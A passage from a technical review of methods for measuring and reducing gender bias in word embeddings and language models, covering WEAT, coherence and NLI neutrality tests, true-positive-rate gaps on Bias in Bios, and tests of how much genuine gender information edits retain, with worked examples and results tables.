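The vectors w and u have length 1, and w′ and u′ are those vectors after projection. For example, suppose an embedding's first coordinate is gender, "receptionist" is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "softball" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Their cosine similarity is 0.744 before projection and 0.6 after it, so β is (0.744 − 0.6)/0.744, or about 19%.

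Before hard debiasing, "receptionist", "waitress" and "bookkeeper" were among the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on the line from "football" to "softball". Afterwards, only "bookkeeper" of these three remained in the top five. We can't tell from this measure whether the link between "bookkeeper" and "softball" has a cause unrelated to gender or comes from gender information outside the gender direction.

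### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of words, such as words about careers and words about family, by how close they lie to male and female words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the paper that compared word vectors with workforce statistics, modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. Each word w first gets a score for its lean:

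s(w) = average cosine with male words − average cosine with female words

The effect size then compares the career words X with the family words Y:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / σ

σ is the standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y. The effect size runs from −2 to 2, and 0 means no difference. Here is a small invented case:

| Word | Set | s |
|---|---|---|
| executive | Career | 0.10 |
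| salary | Career | 0.06 |
| home | Family | −0.04 |
| wedding | Family | −0.08 |

The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.073, so d = 0.14/0.073 = 1.92.

The tester checks whether chance could explain the difference by splitting the words into two equal sets in every possible way and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. Four words can be split in only six ways, and the actual split gives the largest difference, so the probability is 1/6. This is far from significant, even though the effect size is close to its maximum. The original lists have eight words in each set, which can be split in 12,870 ways.

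Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used those lists and found an effect size of 1.81 for career and family in GloVe. The effect size for people taking the psychological test had been 0.72. The researchers warn against comparing the two numbers, because the first describes variation between words and the second describes variation between people.

A high WEAT effect size (d) shows that the two sets differ consistently, but not that the leans are large or that family words are closer to female words than to male ones. Suppose an edit shrinks all four leans in the example to a tenth of their size. The difference between the averages falls to 0.014, but σ shrinks by the same factor, so d is still 1.92. Adding 0.2 to every lean would put all four words closer to the male words, but it wouldn't change d either. Testers should therefore publish the two averages as well as d.

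*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *VERB* (2021), which describes a tool for inspecting debiased embeddings, notes that it may be impossible to remove all the bias that measures like WEAT detect, partly because of how those measures work.

### The Embedding Coherence Test

Dev and Phillips proposed a test that uses only the order in which professions lie near gendered words:

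1. Average the vectors of the masculine words, and separately those of the feminine words.
2. Calculate the cosine of each average with every profession on a list.
3. Rank the professions by closeness to the masculine average, then by closeness to the feminine average.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

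With n professions and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a profession's two ranks. Suppose the masculine ranking is doctor, engineer, teacher, nurse and the feminine ranking is nurse, teacher, doctor, engineer. The rank differences are 2, 2, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. If an edit changes the feminine ranking to doctor, teacher, engineer, nurse, the squares add up to 2 and the correlation rises to 0.8.

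Dev and Phillips ran both tests on GloVe vectors they had trained on Wikipedia. They tried linear projection, and they also tried swapping words such as "he" and "she" in the text at random half the time before training.

| Embedding | WEAT (best is 0) | Coherence, gendered words (best is 1) | Coherence, first names (best is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.623 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| Linear projection | 1.233 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
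| Gendered words swapped in the text | 1.164 | 0.983 | 0.714 |

Projection looks almost perfect on the coherence test with gendered words, but three quarters of the WEAT score remains. Swapping has the best WEAT score of the three methods, but does worse than no debiasing on the coherence test with names. The swaps changed "he" and "she" but not "John" and "Amy", and the WEAT test used gendered words, so it checked the words that the method had altered. The tests should include both names and gendered words, with some of each left out of the edit.

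A coherence score near 1 is also unsurprising after projection. The masculine and feminine averages have almost merged, so ranking the professions by similarity to either one gives almost the same order. The professions could still form a "female" group and a "male" group among themselves.

### Recovering gender from neutral words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for those groups. They tested the Google News embedding after hard debiasing, and a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then delete. They used the lists published with each method to exclude words that are gendered by definition, then recorded whether each remaining word leaned male or female in an ordinary embedding.

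The clustering test used the 500 words with the strongest female lean and the 500 with the strongest male lean. The k-means algorithm divided their edited vectors into two groups by closeness, without any information about gender. The classification test used 5,000 strongly leaning words. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of them predicted the original lean of the other 4,000. Random guessing would score 50% on either test.

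| Test | Google News: unedited / hard debiasing | GloVe: ordinary / gender coordinate deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% / 92.5% | 100% / 85.6% |
| Classification accuracy | 98.25% / 88.88% | 98.65% / 96.53% |

Most of the original lean was therefore still recoverable. Removing one direction out of 300 makes "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he", but it barely changes the similarity between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also measured the share of a word's nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. Across a list of professions, the correlation between this share and the profession's original lean was 0.747 before hard debiasing and 0.606 after.

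They also repeated WEAT with first names instead of words such as "girl" and "brother", which the debiasing methods had handled well. All three gender associations they tested (family and career, arts and mathematics, arts and science) were still statistically significant in both embeddings.

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that these methods mostly hide bias. They are right that the methods mostly hide gender information, but some of what their tests recovered is not a stereotype. The words with the strongest female lean included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those with the strongest male lean included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about sport would form a group even if nobody linked sport with men, and the 2016 goals for debiasing include keeping such groups together. An embedding could therefore meet those goals and do badly on the clustering test. A system that screens CVs could still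 use the same groups to favour men without seeing a pronoun, which is the harm that worries Gonen and Goldberg.

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, addressed part of this objection by training a classifier only on explicitly gendered words, such as "she" and "king", and then applying it to stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer". The classifier had to rely on something that "nurse" shares with "she", so it couldn't simply learn to separate sport from clothing. As a control, they divided the stereotyped words into two random groups 100 times and checked that accuracy differed between the real and random groups.

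The probe was applied to two context-dependent models, BERT-large and ALBERT-large. One of the edits, Sent-debias, projects a gender direction out of a model's output vectors. In ALBERT-large, it made the probe's classifier much less confident but left it almost as accurate as with the unedited model. Even a tiny difference between the vectors reveals gender if it is consistent, and a later classifier can compensate for its size with larger weights.

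Tokpo and colleagues also found that two popular tests gave opposite results for BERT-large. One was a version of WEAT for words in context, and the other compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "he" and "she" in the blank of a sentence such as "_ is a doctor". After Sent-debias, the fill-in-the-blank test showed much less bias and the WEAT version showed more. After Context-debias, which retrains the model to put the vectors of stereotyped words at right angles to those of gendered words, the results were reversed. The researchers think the fill-in-the-blank test is poorly suited to evaluating Sent-debias, because that method changes gendered words more than stereotyped ones and so produces small differences in probability almost automatically.

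### Testing whole sentences

"The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman bought a bagel", so a model should label the pair "neutral". In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) built a test from over 2 million such pairs. They filled the template "The [subject] [verb] a/an [object]" using 164 occupations, 27 verbs and 184 objects. The second sentence in each pair replaces the occupation with one of six gendered words, such as "man" or "lady". They left out gendered occupations such as "nun" and "salesman", so the right answer is always "neutral".

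Three scores summarise the results, and each would be 1 for a perfect model:

- Net neutral is the average probability that the model gives to "neutral".
- Fraction neutral is the share of pairs for which "neutral" is the most probable answer.
- The threshold score is the share of pairs for which the probability of "neutral" is above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.7.

For example, the researchers paired "The driver owns a cabinet" with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. The model with GloVe vectors gave these probabilities:

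| Second sentence | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a cabinet | 0.497 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| The woman owns a cabinet | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.654 |

For these two pairs, net neutral is (0.238 + 0.306)/2 = 0.272, and the other scores are 0. The full test gave the following results for GloVe. The researchers also projected out random directions as a control.

| Score | Unedited | Gender projected out | Random direction projected out |
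|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutral | 0.387 | 0.480 | 0.362 |
| Fraction neutral | 0.394 | 0.519 | 0.405 |
| Probability above 0.5 | 0.324 | 0.474 | 0.323 |
| Probability above 0.7 | 0.114 | 0.297 | 0.118 |

Removing the gender direction clearly helped, since removing a random direction did almost nothing. But the model was still wrong about nearly half the pairs. The improvement was 24% on the net neutral score and 161% on the 0.7 threshold score, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which score it refers to.

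Some of the remaining errors probably have nothing to do with gender. A model might label "driver" and "person" as contradictory just because they are different words. The gap between paired sentences that differ only in the gendered word is better evidence of bias. In the cabinet example, the probability of entailment was 0.497 for the man and 0.040 for the woman. The neutrality scores don't measure this gap, so a tester should calculate it separately. A model can also get perfect neutrality scores by answering "neutral" to everything, including the sentences about the matriarch.

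The sentence test also works for context-dependent models. When Dev and colleagues applied it to BERT, projecting gender out of the initial vectors for words and parts of words, before the model had combined them with their context, reduced the measured bias, but projecting it out of the final vectors did not.

### The true-positive-rate gap

For surgeons, the true-positive-rate gap is:

Gap = |share of women surgeons labelled "surgeon" − share of men surgeons labelled "surgeon"|

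If a classifier recognises 80 of 100 female surgeons and 360 of 400 male surgeons, the rates are 0.8 and 0.9 and the gap is 0.1. Each rate is calculated within one group, so the gap doesn't depend on how many women and men there are.

Much of the research on this gap uses the *Bias in Bios* dataset. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) describes it as 397,340 short biographies from web pages collected between 2014 and 2018.

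The occupations vary greatly in size. Professors make up 30% of the biographies, so overall accuracy depends heavily on them, but the average gap gives every occupation the same weight. Gaps for small occupations need error margins because they are calculated from few biographies. Among rappers, the less common gender has only 136. Prost and colleagues set aside 15% of the data for testing, which leaves about 20 of these, so one extra mistake changes the rate for that group by 5 percentage points.

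Researchers also summarise the gaps for the 28 occupations differently. Prost and colleagues average their absolute values. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) adds them up, and also calculates the correlation between each occupation's signed gap and the share of women in that occupation. The correlation shows whether the errors follow stereotypes, but it can be high even when all the gaps are tiny. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same summary.

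### When debiasing increases the gap

Prost and colleagues trained a neural network to predict people's occupations from their biographies, using GloVe vectors. They compared three ways of reducing bias: deleting gendered words from the biographies, hard debiasing, and "strong debiasing", which treats every word as gender-neutral. They then trained a probe to guess each person's gender from the network's last internal layer.

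| Method | Occupation accuracy | Average true-positive-rate gap | Gender probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing increased the gap by about 31%. The researchers think it did so by making each person's gender easier to detect. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the unedited embedding their small, varied gender associations partly mask the few words that reveal gender, such as "she". Hard debiasing removes those associations from the neutral words but leaves "she" and "he" unchanged.

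If a 20-word biography contains one pronoun with a gender component of 0.5 for a woman or −0.5 for a man, the pronoun shifts the biography's average by 0.025 or −0.025. If the other 19 words have random gender components with a standard deviation of 0.2, they add noise to the average with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √19/20 = 0.044, which is larger than the signal. Hard debiasing removes this noise, so the average then identifies the person's gender every time.

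The real biographies fit this account. The gender components of women's and men's biographies overlapped heavily when averaged over all words, but separated clearly when averaged over gendered words alone. The explanation may still be incomplete, because the network could learn to focus on particular words and so could have picked out "she" even when the surrounding words were noisy. The probe's accuracy also rose by only two points.

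Strong debiasing projects gender out of every word and then gives both words in pairs such as "he" and "she" the same vector. Both steps were necessary. Projection alone gave a gap of 0.103, larger than the unedited embedding's, because "he" and "she" still differed in other directions. Merging the pairs without projection gave a gap of 0.080.

Merging makes the two words in each pair indistinguishable, a drawback that the table doesn't show. That is acceptable for ranking job applicants, but not for a system that has to identify women. Strong debiasing also didn't hide gender completely. The probe scored 66%, well above the 54% it could get by always predicting "man".

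### Bias that returns after retraining

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a fair classifier stays fair when somebody replaces its last layer. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations on *Bias in Bios*, and changed the training data rather than the vectors. In one version they deleted first names and gendered words. In the other two they gave each occupation equal numbers of women and men, either by dropping biographies ("subsampling") or by repeating them ("oversampling"). They then retrained only the last layer of each model, using the original data.

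They also measured how easily a probe could extract gender from the vectors, using a score called compression. The score compares the number of bits needed to transmit everyone's gender label with and without the vectors. A compression of 4 means the vectors reduce the message to a quarter of its length, so higher values mean gender is easier to extract. Unlike accuracy, the score also reflects how many examples the probe needs before it guesses well.

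| Training data | Compression | Correlation of gaps with share of women, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Subsampling appeared to reduce bias by far the most, but most of the bias came back when the researchers retrained the last layer. That layer had learned to ignore the gender information, which was still in the vectors. Deleting gendered words reduced bias much less at first, but the reduction remained after retraining. The compression scores predicted both results.

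LEACE had a similar problem with the same dataset. Anyone who publishes an edited embedding should therefore train a new classifier on it, using ordinary unbalanced data, before claiming that the bias is gone. A company that controls its own classifier also has the option of training it on balanced data. This can make the classifier fairer without any edit to the embedding, as long as nobody retrains it on other data. Orgad and colleagues also trained a last layer on subsampled data without changing RoBERTa, and the correlation was only 0.15.

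### How well embedding tests predict task results

Embedding tests mostly don't predict bias in a task. Orgad and colleagues compared their task results with CEAT, an adaptation of WEAT for context-dependent models. In occupation prediction, CEAT explained at most 8% of the variation in any measure of task bias. Compression explained 5% of the variation in the summed true-positive-rate gaps before retraining and 45% after it.

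The link was stronger in coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a word such as "she" refers to. There, compression explained 82% of the variation in the summed gaps before retraining and 75% after it, while CEAT explained 30% before and almost none after. Compression had an advantage because the researchers calculated it on the same texts as the task results. A probe trained on text from the intended use is therefore likely to be more informative than a standard list of words. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 study with similar results for static embeddings, in which WEAT scores did not track bias in tasks.

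Tokpo and colleagues reached much the same conclusion when they tested three methods for debiasing a language model. None of the methods significantly reduced the true-positive-rate gap on its own. Deleting or swapping gendered words in the biographies did reduce the gap, and swapping them in both the biographies and the language model's training text worked best.

A poor bias score for an embedding is a reason to investigate, since it shows that a system built on the embedding could pick up gender. That system still needs to be tested on its own task, even if the embedding scores well. When the useful label is itself associated with gender, the probe should also compare people with the same label to measure conditional leakage, which is the gender information that the label doesn't account for.

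For systems that rank people, the most direct test is to change only the gender. Tokpo and colleagues did this by swapping gendered words in a biography and measuring how much the prediction changed. For an embedding model that ranks job applications, the same test would swap the names and pronouns, embed the application again and compare its new position in the list with the old one. A drop in its cosine similarity with the job description from 0.71 to 0.70 could be harmless if the next applicant is at 0.60, but it could keep the applicant from getting an interview if ten others are at 0.705.

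Tests for remaining bias need realistic inputs. Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps when they added realistic details to the prompt, so a model that looks fair on a prompt without them may not be fair in an employer's software.

### Effects on other biases

An edit that reduces gender bias can increase another kind of bias. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each edit targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession), and they then measured all four, for a total of 160 edits and 640 evaluations.

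They used StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a model an opening sentence and three possible continuations: a stereotype, the opposite of the stereotype and something unrelated. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of those two to the unrelated sentence. The benchmark combines them:

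ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS)/50

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. If an edit lowers the LMS to 80 and the SS to 55, the score is 80 × 45/50, which is also 72. The combined score can therefore stay the same when a model becomes less biased but worse at language modeling, so any table that reports it should also include the LMS and SS.

Only 20.6% of the edits significantly improved the combined score for the bias they targeted. The score got significantly worse in 31.5% of the evaluations of biases the edits did not target. For example, edits aimed at race lowered the score for profession by an average of 3.2 points. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent these characteristics in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others.

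The method closest to linear projection, which removed a bias direction from the model's second-to-last layer, did worst at reducing stereotypes. It lowered the targeted stereotype score in only 35% of cases, compared with 42.5% for projecting the direction out of the last five layers and 45% for instructions in the prompt. BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's weights, succeeded in 72.5% of cases, but its effects varied most from model to model. Its training also used StereoSet examples, which may have improved its results.

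These results are a reason to test for side effects, but they don't show that side effects are inevitable. More than two thirds of the evaluations of other biases showed no significant harm. The models were small, and several were old by 2025. StereoSet has only 242 usable examples for gender and 78 for religion, so changing a single answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points. Critics have also questioned whether some of its examples measure harmful stereotypes. A team that reduces gender bias should run the same tests for race, religion and any other characteristic that matters to its users, with enough examples to tell a real change from noise.

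## Measuring the information that was kept

Setting every vector to zero would remove all gender bias from an embedding, so a bias score means little without a measure of the information the edit kept. Most researchers measure this too, but with general quality tests that contain very little about gender.

### Why the usual checks miss the loss

The standard checks are word similarity and analogy tests. A similarity test measures the Spearman correlation between people's ratings of how alike pairs of words are and the cosines between the words' vectors. An analogy test completes "man is to king as woman is to" by finding the word nearest to king − man + woman. In *OSCaR*, Dev and colleagues ran both tests on GloVe vectors before and after four edits: linear projection, hard debiasing, INLP (repeated projection) and their own method, OSCaR, which rotates the gender and occupation directions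 apart.

| Embedding | Similarity to human ratings | Analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.697 | 0.674 |
| Linear projection | 0.693 | 0.668 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.695 | 0.672 |
| INLP | 0.686 | 0.663 |
| OSCaR | 0.693 | 0.670 |

Linear projection stopped a model from recognising a matriarch as a woman, but these figures don't reflect that loss. They show no real harm from any edit, and linear projection lowered the similarity score by only 0.004.

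The scores hardly move because few of the items concern gender. Kaneko and Bollegala balanced six similarity benchmarks by adding the other gender's version of a pair wherever it was missing. For example, they would add "baby" and "father" to match "baby" and "mother". WordSim-353, the benchmark in the table, needed only 13 extra pairs, and a benchmark of 2,034 pairs of rare words needed eight. Stereotyped embeddings can also score better on some of the gendered items. In one benchmark, people rated "sexy" as closer to "lady" and "girl" than to "man" and "guy", so successfully removing bias could lower the score.

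In Kaneko and Bollegala's experiments, hard debiasing slightly improved scores on the standard checks. The analogy score rose from 70.3% to 70.7%, although the method did no better than chance on new definitional pairs.

Accuracy on a task can hide the loss in the same way. After linear projection, the F1 score of a GloVe model on ordinary NLI sentences fell only from 87.3 to 87.1, but Dev (2020) points out in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* that only a tiny fraction of those sentences depend on gender. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) found that debiasing made a negligible difference to the average performance of search engines built on word embeddings, but an average over all queries would hide a loss limited to the few that mention gender.

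People notice more of the lost information when they judge relevant words. In *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embedding with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (2020), human raters judged whether analogies generated from an embedding made sense, and the average rating fell from 0.875 to 0.652 after hard debiasing. Researchers still use analogy completion to check quality, for example in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026).

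### WEAT*

Dev and colleagues built two measures of true gender information. WEAT* applies the WEAT formula to words that ought to be gendered, so a high score is good. It compares a set X of seven male words, including "man", "male" and "brother", and a set Y of their seven female counterparts with a male set A and a female set B. In one version, A and B contain only "he" and "she". Another uses 59 words on each side, such as "uncle" and "aunt", and a third uses 700 first names on each side from US Social Security records.

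As in WEAT, each word in X and Y gets a score for its lean, here towards A or B, and the test compares the two sets' average scores. (The printed formula adds up the scores instead of averaging them. With seven words on each side, that would give values near 13, and the published values are all below 2.)

The invented scores below show what WEAT* can and can't detect. One edit divides every score by ten, and the other mixes up the male and female words.

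| Word | Unedited | Shrunk | Mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| brother | 0.16 | 0.016 | −0.01 |
| woman | −0.18 | −0.018 | 0.01 |
| sister | −0.22 | −0.022 | −0.02 |
| **WEAT*** | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.63 |

Like WEAT, WEAT* doesn't detect the shrinking, though it does detect the mixing. An edit could therefore remove 90% of the difference between "man" and "woman" and still get a perfect retention score. The plain difference between the two averages would reveal this loss, since it falls from 0.38 to 0.038 here.

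To find out what score counts as nothing, Dev and colleagues ran the test 1,000 times with random words. The average was 0.001 and the standard deviation was 0.33, so random words will usually score between about −0.66 and 0.66. These are their results for GloVe, with the bias tests alongside:

| Edit | WEAT: occupations / work and home / maths and art (best is 0) | Coherence test (best is 1) | WEAT*: he and she / gendered words / names (high is good) |
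|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.768 / 0.535 / 0.788 | 0.778 | 1.845 / 1.856 / 1.874 |
| Linear projection | 0.618 / 0.168 / 0.282 | 0.982 | 0.385 / 1.207 / 1.389 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.241 / 0.157 / 0.273 | 0.942 | 1.667 / 1.554 / 0.822 |
| INLP | 0.495 / 0.117 / 0.192 | 0.844 | 0.789 / 1.368 / 0.873 |
| OSCaR | 0.235 / 0.170 / 0.307 | 0.980 | 1.361 / 1.396 / 1.543 |

After linear projection, the score for "he" and "she" is 0.385, no better than random words could get. Projection along the line between those two words makes their vectors almost identical, and Dev suggests that the small remaining difference behaves randomly.

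Hard debiasing kept the most information about gendered words but the least about names. It treats pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt" specially, and names don't come in pairs. OSCaR, which has no list of protected words, did about equally well on all three versions.

The random-word check also casts doubt on the bias scores. The unedited score for work and home, 0.535, is already within the range for random words, so this test gives little evidence of any bias to remove. The occupation scores, 0.235 and 0.618, may not differ meaningfully, especially since that test has only three occupations on each side.

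A retention score is as easy to maximise as a bias score, because an unedited embedding gets a perfect result. When Dev and colleagues based OSCaR's gender direction on first names instead of "he" and "she", its WEAT* retention scores were 1.847, 1.857 and 1.875, almost the same as with no edit. They give no bias scores for that version, so it may have kept the information by changing very little.

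### The Sentence Inference Retention Test

The Sentence Inference Retention Test (SIRT) checks whether a model built on the edited vectors can still use true gender information. It uses the same template as the neutrality test, "The [subject] [verb] a/an [object]", but the right answer is never "neutral".

In the entailment set, the subjects have the same gender. "The lady bought a bagel" entails "The woman bought a bagel". The first sentence uses one of 12 subjects:

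- guy, father, grandfather, patriarch, king, gentleman
- girl, mother, grandmother, matriarch, queen, lady

The second sentence uses "man" or "male", or "woman" or "female". The order matters because being a mother implies being a woman, but not the reverse. In the contradiction set, the subjects have different genders, as in "The lady bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel", so either order works. The researchers combined the subjects with the verbs and objects of the neutrality test, matching each verb with objects that made sense. This gave about 47,000 pairs in each set.

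Each set has a net score and a fraction score, calculated as in the neutrality test. If a model gives "entailment" probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.16 for three pairs, net entailment is their average, 0.56. Fraction entailment is 2/3, because "entailment" is the most probable answer for two of the three.

### Results for GloVe

The table gives the net score and then the fraction, as percentages. "Neutral" is the neutrality test, where a higher score means less bias remains. Higher scores for entailment and contradiction mean more information was retained.

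| Edit | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction | Ordinary NLI sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 29.6 | 89.5 / 96.7 | 84.0 / 88.8 | 87.3 |
| Linear projection | 38.2 / 39.7 | 81.0 / 86.5 | 71.5 / 71.3 | 87.1 |
| Hard debiasing | 34.7 / 32.7 | 66.8 / 89.1 | 54.4 / 75.2 | 83.3 |
| INLP | 49.9 / 53.9 | 74.8 / 79.3 | 62.4 / 63.4 | 85.9 |
| OSCaR | 40.0 / 41.4 | 84.5 / 91.1 | 74.7 / 75.9 | 86.9 |

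INLP removed the most bias by far, raising the share of correct neutral answers from 29.6% to 53.9%. But the share of correct contradiction answers fell from 88.8% to 63.4%, so the model often failed to recognize that a lady is not a man. Results on ordinary sentences fell by only 1.4 points, so the change seems mostly limited to gender or to sentences like those in the gender tests. If the model had simply answered "neutral" more often to everything, its results on ordinary sentences would have fallen much further.

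OSCaR beat linear projection on all six gender scores, but it lost 12.9 points on contradictions, and the model still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the neutral pairs.

Linear projection beats hard debiasing by 14 points on net entailment but trails it by nearly three points on the fraction. With hard debiasing, the model usually chose the right answer but gave it a much lower probability. This matters little if a system acts on the most probable answer, but a lot if it acts only above a certain confidence. Hard debiasing also removed the least bias and hurt performance on ordinary sentences the most.

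### Results for RoBERTa

RoBERTa's vectors depend on context, except in its first layer, where each word or piece of a word has a fixed vector. Dev and colleagues edited only that layer, then fine-tuned the whole model on NLI.

| Edit | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction | Ordinary NLI sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 / 32.1 | 94.9 / 98.4 | 97.4 / 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Linear projection | 48.9 / 41.8 | 95.9 / 99.7 | 98.9 / 99.4 | 90.8 |
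| Hard debiasing | 45.0 / 35.6 | 95.1 / 98.6 | 98.7 / 99.3 | 90.5 |
| INLP | 42.8 / 44.0 | 92.8 / 97.1 | 95.4 / 96.4 | 90.8 |
| OSCaR | 56.6 / 58.8 | 95.1 / 99.0 | 99.4 / 99.7 | 90.7 |

Here the edits reduced bias with almost no loss in score. INLP lost just over a point on each fraction score, and the other edits scored slightly higher than the unedited model. The later layers probably supplied the missing information, since they were unedited and fine-tuning could adjust them. Fine-tuning can also undo part of an edit, because each edit was applied only once, at the start, and training could then change the edited vectors.

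These results are less certain than the ones for GloVe. Dev's dissertation reports an earlier run with the same five versions of RoBERTa, in which hard debiasing lowered correct contradictions from 97.7% to 82.8% and linear projection lowered them to 90.5%. Linear projection and OSCaR were also about equal on the neutrality test in that run, at 50.2% and 49.8%, whereas OSCaR is 17 points ahead in the published figures. The earlier run kept linear projection and OSCaR in place during fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference for those two, but both runs applied hard debiasing only once. Neither source reports how much the scores vary between repeated runs. Concluding that nothing was lost would require editing and fine-tuning the model several times.

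The findings also don't carry over to a team that uses RoBERTa's vectors without fine-tuning. Dev and colleagues did not run SIRT on those vectors. They did test them for bias, using the true-positive-rate gap across professions. The gap was 0.19 before editing, 0.18 with hard debiasing, 0.15 with linear projection, 0.14 with OSCaR and 0.13 with INLP.

### Problems with the test words

Dev and colleagues say that some test words also appear in the lists that hard debiasing and INLP use, which may have helped those methods. But in their appendix they say they removed the SIRT words from INLP's list of protected words, which suggests that INLP was at a disadvantage. Dev's dissertation reports the same GloVe scores and describes this removal for both methods, although the printed pairs for hard debiasing still include "king" and "queen". If the researchers did remove the words, INLP treated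 "matriarch" as a neutral word. Its low SIRT scores would then show what happens to gendered words missing from the list, but not how much information INLP keeps when the list is complete.

The paper also says that OSCaR's training and test words don't overlap. But "nurse" is both one of the ten words that define OSCaR's occupation direction and one of the six occupations in the WEAT test, where OSCaR had the best score.

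A more serious problem is that the list of 59 "definitionally male" words for WEAT* includes "manager", "mayor", "governor", "landlord" and "poet", because the female list has words such as "manageress" and "mayoress". The neutrality test treats the same five words as gender-neutral occupations. An embedding that keeps the stereotype of managers as men therefore scores better on WEAT* and worse on the neutrality test. "Brother" and "male" also appear in both X and A, so WEAT* compares each of them with itself, and no edit to the embedding changes that part of the score.

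SIRT's 47,000 entailment pairs contain only 24 combinations of gendered words, since each of the 12 subjects is paired with two others. The remaining variation comes from objects such as bagels and cars. If an edit damaged only "matriarch" and "patriarch", a sixth of the pairs could fail, which is about the size of INLP's drop. Scores for each word would show whether an edit slightly damaged all the words or severely damaged a few rare ones. One entailment label is also doubtful, because a girl who buys a bagel may be a child rather than a woman.

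In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023) proposed SWEAT, a retention test that needs only two word lists. SWEAT randomly splits the male and female lists in half, checks whether each half is closer to the other half of its own list than to the other gender's words, and averages the WEAT score over ten such splits. For gendered words, the score was 1.77 before editing, 1.59 after OSCaR, 1.27 after linear projection, 1.20 after hard debiasing and 0.55 after INLP. Their own method, which repeats OSCaR's rotation after recentring the vectors, kept the score at 1.77.

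They also showed how much it matters to test on new words. Their method cut the WEAT score between gender and career or family from 0.85 to 0.01 when they edited and tested with the same words, but only from 0.91 to 0.37 when they edited with half the words and tested with the other half. That experiment measured bias, but a retention score can also be misleading if it is computed on the words used for the edit.

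### Testing facts and stereotypes side by side

Simple template sentences leave out most of the ways real text conveys gender. *DiFair* (2023) instead tests language models on sentences taken from real text, including 984 whose context determines the gender of a missing word and 1,522 whose context does not.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) used templates to build a larger set of prompts covering pronouns, names, gendered nouns and stereotypes. A factual prompt might be "The sister is nice, isn't", which should continue with "she". The matching stereotypical prompt replaces "sister" with "nurse". They used the prompts to test a debiasing method that switches off individual neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotypical predictions of gender and set them to zero.

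| Probability of each answer | Stereotypical prompts: before / after | Factual prompts: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.7% / 47.0% | 91.5% / 79.9% |
| Other gender | 28.9% / 23.8% | 7.2% / 12.4% |
| Neutral word | 3.4% / 29.2% | 1.3% / 7.8% |

The model improved on the stereotypical prompts but became worse on the factual ones, where nearly half of the probability that correct answers lost went to the wrong gender. Testing only the stereotypical prompts would have missed this loss. A retention test should count neutral and wrong-gender answers separately, because a neutral word such as "they" can be acceptable for a sister, but "he" is an error.

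None of these tests covers the statistical associations that a user may want to keep. WEAT*, SIRT and GKnow test definitions and names, so an edit could pass all three after erasing every fact about the workforce or disease. Sutton and colleagues' comparison with UK employment figures does measure such a loss.

### Displacement and neighbour stability

Measures of how far an edit moves the vectors need no word lists with right answers. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, used two of them:

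Mean displacement = (1/N) Σ ‖v − v′‖

Neighbour stability = (number of a word's k nearest neighbours that stay the same) / k

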